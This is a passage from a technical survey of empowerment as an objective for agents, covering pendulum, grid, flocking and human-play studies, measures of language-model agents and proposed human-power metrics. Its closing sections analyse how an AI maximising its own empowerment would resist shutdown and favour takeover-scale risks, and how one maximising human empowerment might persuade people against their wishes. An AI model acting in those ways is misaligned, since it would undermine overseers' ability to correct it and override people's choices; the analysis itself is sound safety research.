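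The method also raised and balanced a double pendulum with a motor only at its middle joint, and a pole on a cart. In all these tests, the agent had the equations of motion. Tiomkin and colleagues doubt that greedy empowerment could control something as complex as a humanoid robot, and point out that it leads an agent only to a few very specific states. They propose combining it with particular goals and a learned model.

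The explanation also depends on where the noise comes from. The pendulum calculation added a fixed amount of noise to the final reading, so instability magnified the effect of the agent's pushes but not the noise. Instability would also magnify random jolts to the pendulum, so if these were the main source of error, the upright position could lose much of its advantage.

Balancing tasks favour empowerment maximisation because the state people want is also the state with the most empowerment. The same equations describe a pole on a cart and a load hanging from a moving crane on a rigid arm. A crane operator wants the load to hang still, but an empowerment-maximising agent with the same controls would try to swing it up above the crane.

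### Changing the body and the surroundings

Empowerment can also guide the design of an agent's body. In another experiment from 2008, Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an open grid, at various distances from a source whose signal faded with distance. The agent's sensor had up to 20 detectors and reported only which of them received the strongest signal. The researchers used artificial evolution to arrange the detectors, seeking to maximise the agent's four-step empowerment minus a small penalty for each detector.

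Up to 11 cells from the source, the best sensors were compact clusters that registered roughly where the agent stood relative to the source. From 12 cells on, the best sensors were arcs that registered only its direction. Arcs also appeared in the populations at shorter distances but scored lower. The fitness formula was the same throughout, so the change in sensors came from the agent's situation.

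In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) let an agent rebuild a three-dimensional world of blocks inspired by the game Minecraft. Agents with different bodies left visibly different structures. When the world contained hazards, the agent made changes that kept it alive and gave it access to more of the world.

Two design choices influenced these results. The score counted only the places the agent could reach, so moving a block was worthwhile only if it opened a route or kept one open. Salge and colleagues estimated the score by sampling action sequences at random, which can miss rare outcomes. Suppose an agent can reach ten outcomes, and 91 per cent of its sequences lead to the same one while 1 per cent lead to each of the others. A sample of 100 sequences would include between six and seven outcomes on average, so the estimate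 would be about 2.75 bits instead of 3.32. Because the missed outcomes vary from sample to sample, agents in the same world sometimes adapted to it in different ways.

### Rivals that also favour open futures

Two other objectives also steer agents towards open futures. Causal entropic forcing, an idea from physics, favours actions that maximise the entropy of a system's future paths. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose the maximum occupancy principle. It rewards an agent at every step for acting unpredictably and, optionally, for unpredictable results:

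$$H(A \mid s) + w\,H(S' \mid A, s)$$

The weight *w* scales the second term, and the agent maximises the discounted sum over its whole future. This objective adds the noise term $H(S' \mid A,s)$, which empowerment subtracts.

The four rooms used earlier to compare accuracy terms show the difference. The table gives their one-step scores in bits, assuming the dark and noisy rooms also have four actions each.

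| Room | Empowerment | Entropy of outcomes | Occupancy, *w* = 0 | Occupancy, *w* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Reliable | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rich | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Noisy | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The third column is a one-step version of causal entropic forcing. It gives the noisy room the same score as the rich one, although the agent's actions have no effect in the noisy room. Tiomkin and colleagues make the same point with the example of an agent that seeks only varied end states and so might sit in front of a television showing white noise. Their pendulum test couldn't reveal this difference because they ran the "kicked" version instead of the original, and the kicked version leaves out variety that the agent doesn't control.

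Occupancy with *w* = 0 ignores noise, but it scores the dark room as highly as the reliable one because it counts available actions even if they all have the same result.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compared occupancy with empowerment on two tasks. One was a grid of four rooms with food in a corner of each, where the agent lost energy at every step and died if it ran out. An agent that maximised five-step empowerment stayed in the middle of a room, leaving only to eat when its energy ran low and then returning. The occupancy agent ate when it had to and otherwise roamed through all four rooms.

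The other task used a pole on a cart, and the run ended if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart reached the edge of the track. An agent that maximised three-step empowerment held the pole nearly upright. The occupancy agent swung it from side to side while moving along the track, a behaviour the researchers call dancing.

The difference arises because empowerment rewards an agent for having influence but not for using it. Occupancy rewards the agent for varying what it does, and a fall would end the variety, so the agent moves the pole about but keeps it up. Animals vary their behaviour even when nothing requires it, so the experiment counts against empowerment as a full account of animal behaviour. It doesn't show that occupancy is the better objective for a machine, because the occupancy agent was built to produce varied behaviour. Foresight also confounds the comparison, because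 the empowerment agents looked only a few steps ahead while the occupancy agents planned over their whole future.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also made one of the four rooms noisy, so that the agent jumped at random to a neighbouring cell whatever it did. Occupancy agents with a positive *w* spent more time there as *w* rose. More far-sighted agents spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably reach food from it. The researchers didn't test an empowerment agent in this version, although the two objectives should differ most in it.

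An occupancy agent's tendency to stay alive also depends partly on which actions the designer gives a dead agent. A dead agent has one action, "stay", so it scores zero forever. If it could keep choosing among nine actions with no effect, it would score as well on action variety as a living agent. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* similarly argues that a "survival instinct" is implicit in how the model divides the world into actions and states. A dead agent's empowerment would be zero in either case, because empowerment counts distinct results and all nine actions would have the same one.

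### Several agents at once

When several agents share a world, one agent's actions can obscure the effects of another's. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* models the agents as senders on a shared communication channel, where each agent's signal is noise to the others. The method uses water-filling to divide each agent's power among its possible actions, given what the others are doing, and repeats this for every agent until none could gain by changing its allocation alone.

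In the first test, an elastic tendon linked the tips of two pendulums, each controlled by a separate agent with its own motor. Each agent measured its influence over its own pendulum's angle 1.3 seconds ahead. When one motor was much stronger, its agent usually stood its pendulum upright and used the tendon to hold the other down. When the motors were about equally strong, both pendulums could stand upright together. With a torque below about 0.5, neither agent got its pendulum upright.

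The researchers call the joint result cooperation, but neither agent valued the other's success. Each chose its action as if the other would do nothing, and both ended upright because that position gave each more influence. Each generally had less empowerment than a strong agent that dominated a weak one, so domination was still attractive, but the two were too evenly matched for either to dominate.

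The right-hand agent did help when it maximised the left-hand agent's empowerment instead of its own. The left-hand pendulum then stood up in many cases where its motor would otherwise have been too weak, and a stronger right-hand agent could make up for a weaker left-hand motor.

The second test used a simulated flock of 125 members. In the standard model, each member turns towards the average heading of its neighbours, and the whole flock soon flies the same way. As the flock aligned, average empowerment fell because members lost control over their own headings. When each member could also steer to maximise its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams flying in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher.

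Charlesworth and Turner had earlier found nearly the opposite. Their agents maximised the number of different views they could come to see, and they formed a single flock with a shared heading. The two objectives are closely related, and the 2026 study attributes importance to what the agents sensed, which was their own heading in that study and a view of their neighbours in the earlier one. We therefore can't predict whether agents that keep their options open will stick together without specifying which options count.

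### People at play

Researchers who study human play, such as Brändle and colleagues in their Little Alchemy study, have to infer a motive to maximise empowerment from what players do. Melnikoff and colleagues also found that adults maximised empowerment, and linked it to "flow", the feeling of effortless mastery. Salge and colleagues cite a control task in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more empowerment. We would expect the better performance whatever people's motives were, because better controls make a task easier.

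The study of Crafter players described at the start has since added a comparison with machines. Lidayan and colleagues analysed 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults, and trained agents in the same game for a million steps each. One type of agent was rewarded for visiting varied states, another for gaining information, and a third for unlocking the game's achievements. Adults scored higher than the first two types, which were intrinsically motivated, on every measure of exploration. Children did about as well as the information-seeking agents, except that they covered more of the map.

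In the results published in November 2026, adults who unlocked more achievements scored higher on all three intrinsic measures: variety of states visited, information gain and empowerment. This revises the earlier finding that information gain was unrelated to achievements. Among children, only variety and empowerment were clearly related to achievements. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children gain information without making progress because they try many actions that have no effect.

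They also suggest that empowerment may help explain why people explored better than the agents. The comparison gives this little support, because they didn't train an agent to seek empowerment, which would have taken too much computation. The information-seeking agents also had higher empowerment scores than the children, although nobody had rewarded them for empowerment, so a high score can come from exploring for some other reason.

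Another explanation is that the players were pursuing specific goals. A child who is trying to make a pickaxe will gain new options along the way, whether or not the child wants them. Among the ten children who talked to themselves enough for analysis, those who mentioned goals more often, such as getting meat or cutting down a tree, also unlocked more achievements (a correlation of 0.80). With so few children, the figure is very uncertain, and eager players may simply talk more about what they are doing.

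Yiu and colleagues' study separates these motives better, because people chose which machines to keep when there was no task left to do. Their choices, described earlier, are some evidence that adults value control for its own sake, and weaker evidence that children do. Children still used controllability as a clue to how the machines worked.

### Measuring language-model agents

In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) use empowerment to measure agents that weren't trained to seek it. These agents run on language models, read descriptions of their surroundings and write out their actions. Song and colleagues wanted a test of general ability that doesn't require someone to design and score tasks.

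They estimate effective rather than potential empowerment. For each action, they pick a later moment at random, with nearer moments more likely, and ask how much the action reveals about what the agent will observe then. Text makes this difficult, because "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state in different words. Their method, EELMA, works as follows:

1. A pretrained language model, with some further training, turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that similar meanings get similar numbers.
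2. One scoring function learns to pick out the real later observation from a batch of others, using only the current observation.
3. A second function does the same using the action as well.
4. The average difference between the two scores is the estimate.

This again compares two forecasters. Each function alone gives a lower bound on the information it uses, but the difference between two lower bounds can be too high or too low.

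Song and colleagues first tested the method in text versions of a five-by-five grid and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves four disks among three rods. The true empowerment values were known in both, and the method's estimates ranked states in nearly the right order, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94. The estimates also remained accurate when another model reworded the observations, whereas simple counting made much larger errors.

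When Song and colleagues made the tasks harder by adding boxes to a grid or disks to the puzzle, the agents' estimated empowerment fell as a share of the maximum possible, and their average reward fell too. They also report a strong correlation between estimated empowerment and average task performance in realistic tests of web browsing and tool use. They suggest using the estimate to monitor agents, because actions with unusually high estimates often marked turning points in a task. Their validation used GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models.

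Part of the link with success comes from how the data were collected. In the grid and the puzzle, the agent's instructions gave it a randomly chosen goal that the estimator didn't see. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor and is told to go to the left end or the right end with equal probability. If it is competent, its first step carries one full bit of information about its final position. But the step has little effect on that position, because an agent nudged one step the wrong way would turn round and still reach its goal. The first step predicts the outcome because both depend on the hidden goal.

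An agent that reliably reaches whatever goal it is given will therefore score well, so the estimate is a reasonable test of competence across many goals. It is a weaker test of how much any single action influences the future. It would also miss competence at a single task, because an agent that solved one puzzle perfectly, always making the same move from the same position, would score zero.

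## Does a higher score mean more control over what matters?

Empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent can choose between, whether or not anyone cares about the differences. An agent can therefore have a high score but almost no control over anything important. Some of these mismatches are easy to fix, for example by measuring a different part of the world. Others remain unless the measure accounts in some way for what people or agents might want.

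### Echoes, mirrors and notebooks

The original definition of empowerment measures how much an agent's actions influence its later observations. Cannell points out that in a text-based world, an agent could get close to maximum empowerment with a command that repeats whatever it types. If the agent can type any 20 characters, using 26 letters and a space, and then sees them on its screen, it has 95 bits of empowerment. A mirror similarly gives an agent with a camera high empowerment, because every pose produces a different image.

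Cannell's remedy is to measure influence over the state of the world instead. This works for the mirror, because the agent's pose is already part of the state and its reflection adds nothing. It works less well for the echo, because the text on the screen is also part of the world. If the state includes the screen, all 95 bits still count.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example, in which someone writes down everything the agent does. Suppose this person follows the grid walker and notes every move it attempts, including moves into walls. Each of the 9.8 million ten-step sequences then produces a different page of notes, so the walker's ten-step empowerment on open floor rises from 7.79 bits to 23.2. It would also have 23.2 bits in a corner, or in a cupboard where it couldn't move. A researcher could leave the notes out of the state, but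 a rule that ignored all marks on paper would also ignore contracts and written orders.

### Distinctions and consequences

A score can also be far too low for what is at stake. In another example from Amodei and colleagues, an agent has a button that cuts off electricity to a million homes. It can press the button or not, so it has 1 bit of empowerment, while an agent that can switch 20 desk lamps on or off independently has 20 bits.

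Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an AI system for having empowerment, so that it would avoid positions from which it could easily do damage. They concluded that the idea would not quite work as written, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control its surroundings rather than how large its total impact could be. They still saw empowerment as evidence that a simple formula can capture a very general notion of influence, and they left better variants to future research.

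Describing the world in more detail doesn't raise the button's score. A researcher could record the supply to each home separately, but the agent could still produce only two outcomes, all on or all off. Ranking the button above the lamps would require information about how much each outcome matters, and Klyubin and colleagues designed empowerment to work without it.

### Actions an agent could never find

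The capacity formula allows any distribution over action sequences, including sequences the agent has no way of working out. In Cannell's example, a fairly short string of characters, sent over the internet today, would give any of us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency. By the formula, that money is as accessible as the money in our own bank accounts, because the right sequence exists and is no longer than the one we use to log in.

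A safe with a six-digit code shows how large the error can be. The safe either opens or stays shut, so a person at the keypad has 1 bit of empowerment over it, whether or not they know the code. To reach that 1 bit, they would have to enter the correct code half the time. Someone who enters codes at random opens the safe once in a million attempts, and the mutual information between their entries and the state of the door is only about 0.00002 bits.

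Conditioning on what the person knows can correct this for the safe, as in the T-shaped maze described earlier. If all million codes are equally likely, every entry has the same chance of working, so the capacity is zero. The correction is harder for the fortune because an account's public key mathematically determines the private key that unlocks it. An agent that knew the public key and had unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty left, whereas a real agent has the same information but can't do the computation.

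Cannell suggests counting only the states an agent can probably reach, based on a realistic model of its future computation. Heitzig and Potham built limits of this kind into a measure of human power in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025). They model a person as acting partly from habit and partly by imperfect choice, with limited information. The measure depends on how often this person would succeed, so a safe whose code the person doesn't know would add almost nothing to their measured power.

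### An agent that someone can unplug

The standard formula treats the agent as a black box outside the world that can always send any signal. Cannell notes that a real agent's signals travel along a physical wire, which someone could unplug. Suppose a robot arm has eight commands with different results, giving it 3 bits of one-step empowerment. A model that assumes commands always reach the motors will predict 3 bits even for a future in which someone has cut the wire, while a model that includes the wire will predict zero.

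The definition of an action needs similar care. Suppose the designer defines an action as whatever appears in a particular memory location, and the measured state includes that location. An unplugged robot would then still seem to have influence, because each command would leave a different pattern in memory. Cannell argues that the agent should learn a flexible model of its physical influence instead.

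Simulation designers can solve this problem by hand, as they did for caught players in the game modelled on Pac-Man, but an agent in the real world would have to learn such facts about itself.

Cannell thinks these problems matter little for AI safety, because any powerful AI would have to overcome them anyway. That is a good reason to expect such an AI to learn that someone could unplug it. But its designers may have set the formula that scores its options before it learned this, and the formula might not use that information.

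### Counting goals

Another response is to count the goals a person could achieve rather than the outcomes they could cause. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, call their version individual power and propose it as part of an objective for AI systems. For a person in state *s*,

$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

Here $C_g(s)$ is the probability that the person would achieve goal *g* if they pursued it, discounted if the goal takes longer. The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so goals the person can reliably achieve count for more than uncertain ones. With ζ = 2, someone who can achieve any of four goals with certainty has 2 bits of power, and someone with a 50% chance of achieving each has 0 bits.

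Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a list of requirements. For example, adding an impossible goal shouldn't change a person's power, and power in two unrelated situations should add up. The requirements don't determine ζ, but Heitzig and Potham favour 2 because someone whose outcome depends entirely on chance then scores as far below zero as someone with full control scores above it.

Individual power resembles an accuracy objective discussed earlier, influence with a loss penalty. If every outcome that can occur in a room counts as a goal, the dark, reliable, rich and noisy rooms have 0, 2, 2 and −4 bits of individual power at ζ = 2, the same as their scores on that objective at β = 1. Heitzig and Potham prove more generally that, for a single choice by a fully rational person, individual power is at least as high as the best achievable value of influence minus (ζ − 1) times the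 noise.

When people make mistakes, a higher score no longer means more control over what matters. Suppose someone choosing from a menu is 11 times as likely to pick the item they want as any other single item.

| Items on the menu | Chance of picking the wanted item | Empowerment (bits) | Individual power, ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 55% | 3.32 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 10% | 6.64 | 0.00 |

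As the menu grows, individual power peaks at ten items and then falls, but empowerment keeps rising because it is calculated as if the person could reliably make any selection.

However, individual power doesn't solve the problem of the million homes. Turning the electricity on and turning it off are two goals, so the person with the button still has 1 bit of individual power. The harm would appear only if someone also measured the individual power of the people living in the homes.

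### What events reveal about a person's goal

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig connected the two kinds of measure in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*. They imagine a person who has one of *N* possible goals, all equally likely, and an observer who doesn't know which. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal and the series of states that follows. It is zero if the person acts the same way whatever they want, and $\log_2 N$ if the observer can always work out the goal from those states.

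Their main theorem is a chain of inequalities:

$$\text{floor from attainment} \;\le\; \text{goal revelation} \;\le\; \text{directed information} \;\le\; \text{empowerment}$$

Empowerment here means the closed-loop version, measured over the whole series of states. It can't be lower than the directed information that the person's actual behaviour produces.

Directed information can't be lower than goal revelation, because a goal affects the world only through what the person does. Any difference between the two comes from variation in the person's actions that the goal doesn't explain, such as experimenting or hesitating. If the goal and situation fully determine the person's actions, the two are equal.

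Ordinary mutual information would not do here, because it also counts people's reactions to events, as in the umbrella example.

The floor comes from imagining an observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever they got. If people usually achieve their goals, this guess is usually right. A standard result called Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty can remain when someone can guess correctly that often. With $c = 2^{W(s)}/N$, the floor is

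$$B = \log_2 N - h(c) - (1-c)\log_2(N-1)$$

where $h(c)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *c*. If *c* is below $1/N$, the floor is zero. With ζ = 1 and no discount, *c* is the average chance of success. For four goals, the floor is 2 bits if the person always succeeds, 0.96 bits if they succeed 80 per cent of the time, and zero at 25 per cent, which an observer could match by guessing at random. The argument requires that no series of events satisfies two goals at once.

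The theorem guarantees that a person with high individual power also has high goal revelation and high empowerment, but it does not guarantee the converse.

### The toggle board

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show this with a person in a hall that leads to four rooms. The person's goal is to enter one particular room, and nobody can leave a room after entering it. The hall also has a board with seven on–off switches unrelated to any of the goals. At each of three steps, the person can try a door, flip one switch or wait. A machine lets either the switches or the doors work, but not both.

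If the switches work, each step has eight possible results, because the person can flip one of seven switches or leave the board unchanged. Three steps therefore give 8³ = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay in the hall throughout. That gives 13 histories, or 3.70 bits.

| What works | Empowerment (bits) | Goal revelation (bits) | Chance of achieving the goal |
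|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 9.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Doors | 3.70 | 2 | 100% |

A machine that maximised the person's empowerment would therefore lock every door and turn on the board. Pushing at a locked door would do nothing, so an observer would learn nothing about which room the person wanted.

The board still scores higher than the person when we count only final states instead of whole histories, though the gap is smaller. After three steps, the board has 64 possible final settings and the person has five possible final locations, so the scores are 6 bits and 2.32 bits.

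A longer horizon usually makes the problem worse:

| Steps | Switches, whole history (bits) | Doors, whole history (bits) | Switches, final state (bits) | Doors, final state (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.32 | 3.00 | 2.32 |
| 3 | 9.00 | 3.70 | 6.00 | 2.32 |
| 10 | 30.0 | 5.36 | 7.00 | 2.32 |
| 100 | 300 | 8.65 | 7.00 | 2.32 |

Each extra step gives the person another chance to flip a switch, but there are only four goals, so revelation cannot exceed 2 bits. When the measure covers only the final state, the board's score levels off at 7 bits, because seven switches have 128 possible settings. Adding up discounted scores from several horizons would not help, because the board scores higher at every horizon.

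Lengthening the horizon can even make a useless option outscore one that it would otherwise score below. With one switch on the board and a measure that covers whole histories, the doors score higher up to four steps and the switch from five steps on. With three switches and a measure that covers only the final state, the doors score higher at one step and the board from two steps on.

This complicates the repair mentioned earlier for the traveller choosing between towns and cities, which was to measure influence over whole trajectories. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), also suggests this repair. On the toggle board, it would turn a difference of a few bits into one that grows without limit.

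Ruiz-Serra and colleagues expect realistic environments to contain many more distinctions than people have goals. For example, someone might care whether a room is clean, but not where each speck of dust is. How much this matters depends on how many of those distinctions a person can control within the horizon.

### Buttons that do the wrong thing

Goal revelation can also be high when people never get what they want. Suppose a person has two possible goals and a button for each. Each button works 90 per cent of the time when pressed, and otherwise the same failure occurs whichever button was pressed. An observer learns the goal whenever a button works, so revelation is 0.9 bits, compared with a floor of 0.53 bits.

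If someone swaps the wires so that each button produces the other result, and the person keeps pressing the same buttons as before, their chance of success falls from 90 per cent to zero. But an observer who knows about the swap can still infer the goal from the result, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits. Empowerment also stays at 0.9 bits, because each button still has a distinct effect. Only individual power and the floor derived from it change.

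Most people would soon notice the swap and succeed again by pressing the other button. The swap is more worrying when the interface is complicated or its wiring keeps changing. Reddy, Levine and Dragan had already found that shuffling the keys of an assistive interface does not change the information between commands and results. They added a reward for commands that depend on the situation, assuming that people give noisier commands when an interface is confusing. Even without that assumption, individual power falls after a shuffle, but only if the model of the person's behaviour is accurate.

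Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also derive a lower bound on revelation that applies when goals overlap, and an operator could estimate it from records of a system in use. The bound compares how often people achieve the goal they are pursuing with how often they would achieve a randomly chosen goal by chance. If there are ten possible goals and an average session satisfies two of them, the chance rate is 20 per cent. Revelation is then at least 1.65 bits if people achieve their own goal 90 per cent of the time, but the bound falls to zero if they achieve it only 20 per cent of the time.

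If they never achieve their own goal, though, the floor rises again to 0.32 bits, because consistent failure also provides information about what they wanted. An operator would therefore have to check the success rate too. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the floor to monitor a system but not to train it, because rewarding the system for its score would corrupt the measurement.

### How often the measures agree

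The toggle board and the swapped buttons are deliberately extreme examples. To test less contrived settings, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes, and each action led to each outcome with a random probability. Every outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve their goal.

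| Measure | Average over 50,000 states (bits) |
|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.585 |
| Goal revelation | 0.497 |
| Floor from attainment | 0.274 |

The inequalities held in every state, as the theorem implies. Average individual power was 1.228 bits, higher than average empowerment. This is consistent with the theorem, because only the floor has to be below empowerment, not individual power itself.

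An observer would have needed 2.32 bits to identify the goal with certainty. Most of the shortfall, 1.69 bits, arose because different actions could lead to the same outcome. Another 0.14 bits arose because the same action was best for two different goals in about a third of states.

In these environments, empowerment was a fairly good guide to the other measures. The same state was best for both empowerment and revelation in 57.8 per cent of environments, and for both revelation and the floor in 41.8 per cent. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2 per cent of the time, though Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare the results with a coin flip. Near misses were also common, with the highest-revelation state ranking on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

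The simulation favoured agreement, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge, because it had no irrelevant switches or swapped buttons. It also used a one-step horizon, so it couldn't show the effect of a longer one. Agreement was weaker in environments with more actions and outcomes.

### Which measures avoid the problem?

Effective empowerment avoids the toggle problem as long as people pursue their goals. Someone who wants to enter a room has no reason to touch the switches, so their behaviour produces zero bits of influence when only the board works and 2 bits when the doors work. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) uses a measure of this kind to train AI assistants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues apply the toggle result to that paper too, but by their own calculation, a person who tries only to enter rooms exerts no influence on the board.

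Effective empowerment still depends on people's behaviour in unhelpful ways. A bored person who gave up on the doors and flipped switches at random could score the full 9 bits. Someone who wanted the same room every time would score zero even with the doors working, like the walker that always takes the same route. Swapping the buttons doesn't change effective empowerment either.

Myers and colleagues prove that, with a long enough horizon, a person's average reward is at least an amount that grows with the square root of effective empowerment. The proof assumes that the person could eventually reach every state, which rules out rooms that nobody can leave. It also assumes that the person's possible rewards are spread evenly over all states, so the person is as likely to care about the settings of the board as about the rooms, and the switches are no longer useless. The theorem therefore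 doesn't show that effective empowerment would help someone with a few specific goals.

Individual power avoids the problems with both the toggle board and the swapped buttons, but only if someone has drawn up a suitable list of goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that a list that divides some goals more finely than others can distort the result. For example, a person who is certain to get whichever they choose of tea or coffee has 1 bit of power. If the list treats eight brands of tea as separate goals, the same person has 3.17 bits.

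As an alternative, Heitzig and Potham consider making every possible state a goal, so that nobody has to choose the list. But every setting of the toggle board would then be a goal too. Over three steps and without a discount, the person's individual power would equal their empowerment over the final state, which is 6 bits with the switches working and 2.32 bits with the doors working.

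## What would follow if a capable AI pursued empowerment?

A capable AI could pursue its own empowerment or people's. The formula is nearly the same in both cases, but the risks differ. An AI that pursues its own empowerment may compete with people for influence. If it pursues theirs, it would try to give them influence, and the risk is in how it would treat people who want something other than influence.

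### Power as a final goal

In arguments about AI and power, power is usually a means to other goals, which leaves exceptions, such as the patient agents whose goals lead them into the pit. An AI that maximises its own empowerment has no other goals that could make it an exception. It also never has enough power, whereas an agent that wants power to build a bridge has less use for it once the bridge is built.

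An AI that pursued empowerment would have a direct reason to keep itself running, since an agent that has been permanently shut down has no empowerment. If it knew that someone could shut it down permanently, it would resist even if it had no other goal.

The logarithm in the formula limits how much risk the AI should take for small gains. Suppose it can bring about roughly a million states, which gives it 20 bits of empowerment at every step. A plan that would double that number but might get it permanently shut down would add only 1 bit if it succeeded, so the plan is worthwhile only if the chance of shutdown is below 1 in 21, or 4.8 per cent. A plan that multiplied its options by a thousand would add about 10 bits and justify a risk of up to one third. The AI would therefore accept much more risk for a takeover than for a minor seizure of power.

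People would matter to this AI only as far as they affected its influence. It might cooperate with them while they were about as strong as it was. But in the experiment with linked pendulums, a much stronger agent usually held the weaker one down.

Hayashi and Takahashi argued that an ideal reward-maximiser would also seek power for its own sake, but their derivation doesn't establish this. A designer would have to choose such a goal, or training would have to produce it by accident. The goal might also be hard to spot. Cannell concedes that an AI seeking its own empowerment and one seeking ours would behave very similarly at first, because both would start by gaining knowledge and resources.

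### Penalising empowerment

A designer could instead subtract empowerment from the reward for a task, so that the AI maximises

$$\text{reward} - \beta E_n(s)$$

The aim is to discourage the AI from gaining power it doesn't need. If two methods do a job equally well, even a small β makes it choose the one that gives it less influence.

A larger β can make the agent abandon its job. Suppose the hall walker earns a reward of *r* at every step for work it can do only in the hall. At a long horizon, it has 4.32 bits of empowerment in the hall and 2.00 in the pit, so it would leave for the pit if *r* were below 2.32β. If it could also shut itself down, reducing its empowerment to zero, it would do so whenever *r* was below 4.32β.

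The penalty also has the flaw that led Amodei and colleagues to doubt the idea. It would be 20β for controlling the 20 desk lamps described earlier, but only β for controlling the button that cuts off power to a million homes. An AI that had to give up one of them would incur a smaller penalty by keeping the button.

Another problem with the penalty is that empowerment measures only what an agent can still change. An AI could start a machine that nobody can stop and then lock itself out of the controls. Its empowerment would fall to zero while the machine kept running. The penalty therefore gives the AI a reason to fix outcomes early and irreversibly. Penalising effective empowerment wouldn't help, because an AI that always cuts the power has an effective empowerment of zero.

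A more selective penalty would exempt the parts of the world that the task involves. A cleaning robot, for example, would be penalized for any influence over bank accounts but not for influence over the floor. This is more practical, but someone has to decide what to exempt, and empowerment was supposed to make that kind of list unnecessary.

### Cannell's case for empowering people

Cannell proposes that an AI should maximise human empowerment, which would spare it from having to learn a detailed model of human values. The argument runs as follows:

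1. In realistic environments, nearly all long-term goals lead to the same intermediate aim, which is empowerment.
2. A capable AI will therefore find some approximation of empowerment useful as a motivation.
3. It will also have a detailed model of the world that includes itself and other agents.
4. The difference between a selfish AI and an altruistic one then comes down to whose empowerment it calculates.

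Cannell infers that most technical obstacles to an altruistic AI would also be obstacles to a selfish one. Cannell also claims that empowerment has the advantage of being a durable objective, while the human values that differ most from it are the most likely to change as people do. An AI that locked in today's version of those values could do lasting harm.

The POWER theorems don't establish the first step, the convergence claim. The fourth step doesn't follow from the other three, as a commenter pointed out, because even if an AI had excellent models of people, there could be no reliable way to make it care about the right part of those models.

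Cannell accepts that this is a fundamental problem and suggests copying a solution that evolution may have found, in which a simple built-in detector responds to rough signs of something important, such as another person, and the brain finds the right learned concept by matching it to the detector's signals. Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, wants to see the exact detector before trusting this. Byrnes gives the example of a person who feels bad on learning that someone else is helpless. That feeling might lead them to help, but they could also get rid of it by not thinking about the other person or by no longer seeing them as someone who matters.

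### Would people want what it wants for them?

Byrnes's main objection is that people want to have fun and avoid suffering for their own sake, and empowerment measures neither. Two people with the same options have the same empowerment score, even if one is in constant pain.

Cannell replies that much of what people enjoy comes from drives that evolved because they made our ancestors more capable. Games are fun largely because they let us gain skill and control, so an AI that empowered us would have reason to preserve fun. In *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety* (2022), Byrnes answers that a strong optimiser would find the cases where empowering people doesn't preserve what they enjoy. For example, a system of automated contracts might coordinate people better than trust and friendship do. An AI that cared only about empowerment could then remove those feelings, and Byrnes would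 count that as a loss even if the contracts worked well.

This leads to the fear that long-run optimisation would erase human values. Charlie Steiner compared people's changing values to rivers. If every river runs to the same ocean, nothing in the ocean shows where the water came from. An AI might similarly turn people with very different aims into people who want only power.

Cannell calls this "obviously incorrect", because an AI that maximises your ability to achieve your long-term goals has no incentive to change those goals. It would also have to preserve your identity for "your" empowerment to mean anything. Steiner replied that the AI would treat identity as a constraint and change everything the constraint allowed.

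Which of them is right depends on whether the AI scores a person's empowerment at a single moment or over a whole future. Empowerment at one moment depends on what the person could do, so changing their wishes doesn't affect it. Over time, their wishes affect where they go, and so how empowered they are later. Suppose someone in the hall wants to go through the one-way door into the pit. The table shows what an AI would gain from three responses if it added up the person's long-horizon empowerment from the next step on, with γ = 0.99.

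| The AI's response | Person's empowerment at each later step (bits) | Discounted total (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Let them enter | 2.00 | 198 |
| Brick up the door | 4.00 | 396 |
| Persuade them to stay | 4.32 | 428 |

Changing the person's mind scores best because the pit still counts as a place they could go. Cannell argues that an AI smarter than people would do better to create wealth for them than to make them want it more. That may often be true, but the AI could do both.

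Byrnes expects the same problem with spending. The AI would prefer people to hoard their power and would have a reason to stop them from wanting to spend it. Cannell's answer is to score empowerment at a fixed date, so an AI that maximised human empowerment in 2048 would not care what people did with it in 2049. Byrnes agrees that this removes this particular problem. But Cannell then suggests replacing the single date with a continuous schedule, which brings back the sum over time. The proposal would then depend on the added model of short-term values and the weight it gets.

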